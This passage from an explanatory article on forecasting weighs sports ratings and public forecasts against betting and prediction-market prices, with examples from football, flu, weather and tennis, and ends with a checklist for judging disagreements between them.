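*A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) estimates the strength of two teams by adjusting their scoring rates until they reproduce the last pre-match prices on the Betfair exchange for the result and the total number of goals. The model then updates its forecast during the match. Without those prices, it predicted 52.9% of results correctly before kick-off, compared with 56.8% for Betfair.

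### When a rating deserves more weight

Many useful questions have no market. In March 2026 the Italian club Fiorentina were 16th in the league with 12 matches left, and their coach might have wanted to know which match mattered most for avoiding relegation. Pitcan simulated the rest of the season with the goals model that had added nothing to the odds. Fiorentina's chance of survival was 98.7% if they won at Lecce and 91.4% if they lost, a difference of 7.3 percentage points. For the home match against Inter, the eventual champions, the difference was only 3.3 percentage points, so the Inter match was the better one for resting a tired player.

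A rating or public forecast also deserves more weight when there is little trading. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) studied 16 Polymarket markets on US flu hospitalisations, with about $15,000 to $25,000 of trading in an average week. They combined the market prices with FluSight, a public forecast that pools the work of many research groups. The combination with the best Brier score gave the market prices no weight.

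In the first of these markets, prices implied a 7.84% chance that the cumulative total would be lower than the one already reported, which was impossible. Sixteen markets in one season are a small sample. The comparison also averaged prices over the whole time each market was open, so some of those prices may have been older than the FluSight forecasts.

Weather markets did better, but their lead depended on the quality of the public forecast. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, studied Kalshi contracts for seven US cities. An hour after trading opened, the market's typical error was 10% smaller than that of the best single public forecast. When Crosier combined six public forecasts, refitting the weights each day using only earlier days, the market's lead shrank to 3%. In Miami, where temperatures are easier to predict, the market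 had no consistent lead over the best public forecast.

Ratings can also deserve more weight for distant events, because traders have less reason to correct a price if it means tying up their money for a year. Direct evidence is scarce. On 76 market questions, some with deadlines as late as 2050, *AIA Forecaster* gave the price a weight of only 14%, but the 95% interval ran from 0% to 58%.

Some users need a number that they can explain and that betting cannot change. Tournament organisers use measures of past strength to seed teams, which affects whom each team plays. If they used odds, a club's supporters could try to improve its seeding by betting on it. *Are penalty shootouts better than a coin toss?* (2025) adds that decision-makers may find Elo's fixed formula more persuasive than odds driven by market sentiment. Goto and colleagues suggest that ratings derived from odds could make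 tournaments fairer, but bettors could still manipulate those ratings. With K at 175, bets that moved the expected result by 0.05 would add almost nine points to a team's rating. The effect would fade over the next few matches, but the seeding might already be fixed by then.

Csurilla and Csató (*Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions*, 2026) left out betting odds because they wanted forecasts that organisers could make before a competition began. They compared Elo ratings from 1 September with the previous season's squad values from Transfermarkt, a website whose users estimate what players are worth. The test covered 600 matches in Europe's two main club competitions. The scores below are ranked probability scores, which resemble Brier scores but penalise a forecast of a home win more if the away team wins than if the match is drawn.

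| Forecast | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Past frequencies of each result | 0.2307 |
| Elo | 0.1973 |
| Squad values | 0.1953 |
| Mix with fitted weights | 0.1948 |
| Mix with equal weights | 0.1943 |

The equal mix was better than Elo alone by a small but significant margin. Weights fitted to earlier seasons did no better than equal ones. Csurilla and Csató concluded that seeding by Elo would be close to optimal, so organisers would lose little accuracy by choosing the simpler measure.

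### Checking a disagreement

When a price and a rating are far apart, a reader can look for the reason before averaging them:

1. How much money would move the price? If the gap between bid and offer is wide, or few contracts are waiting, the last trade may reflect one person's opinion.
2. Has there been news since the rating's last update? A price that moved just after an injury report probably reflects it.
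3. Do the two forecasts cover the same thing? Three of the six weather forecasts that Crosier used predict the daytime high, while the Kalshi contracts settle on the high for the whole calendar day.
4. Who traded? Polymarket's records can show whether one account did most of the buying.
5. What does the rating leave out?

Tennis Abstract's *Why Do My Forecasts (Sometimes) Sharply Differ From Betting Markets?* gives examples of the last problem. Its Elo ratings made Milledge Cossu the favourite against Alafia Ayeni at a minor tournament, while the odds strongly favoured Ayeni, who won in 68 minutes. The ratings exclude the lowest level of professional tennis, where Ayeni had played most of his matches that year. Cossu had few professional results at any level. The ratings also treat all clay courts alike, so they underrated Rafael Nadal on the slow clay of the French Open.

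If the rating is missing important news or is based on too few matches, the price should get nearly all the weight. If a few small trades could have produced the price, it should get much less. If none of these problems explains the gap between the price and the rating, the best guide is a weight that has already worked on similar events that weren't used to choose it.
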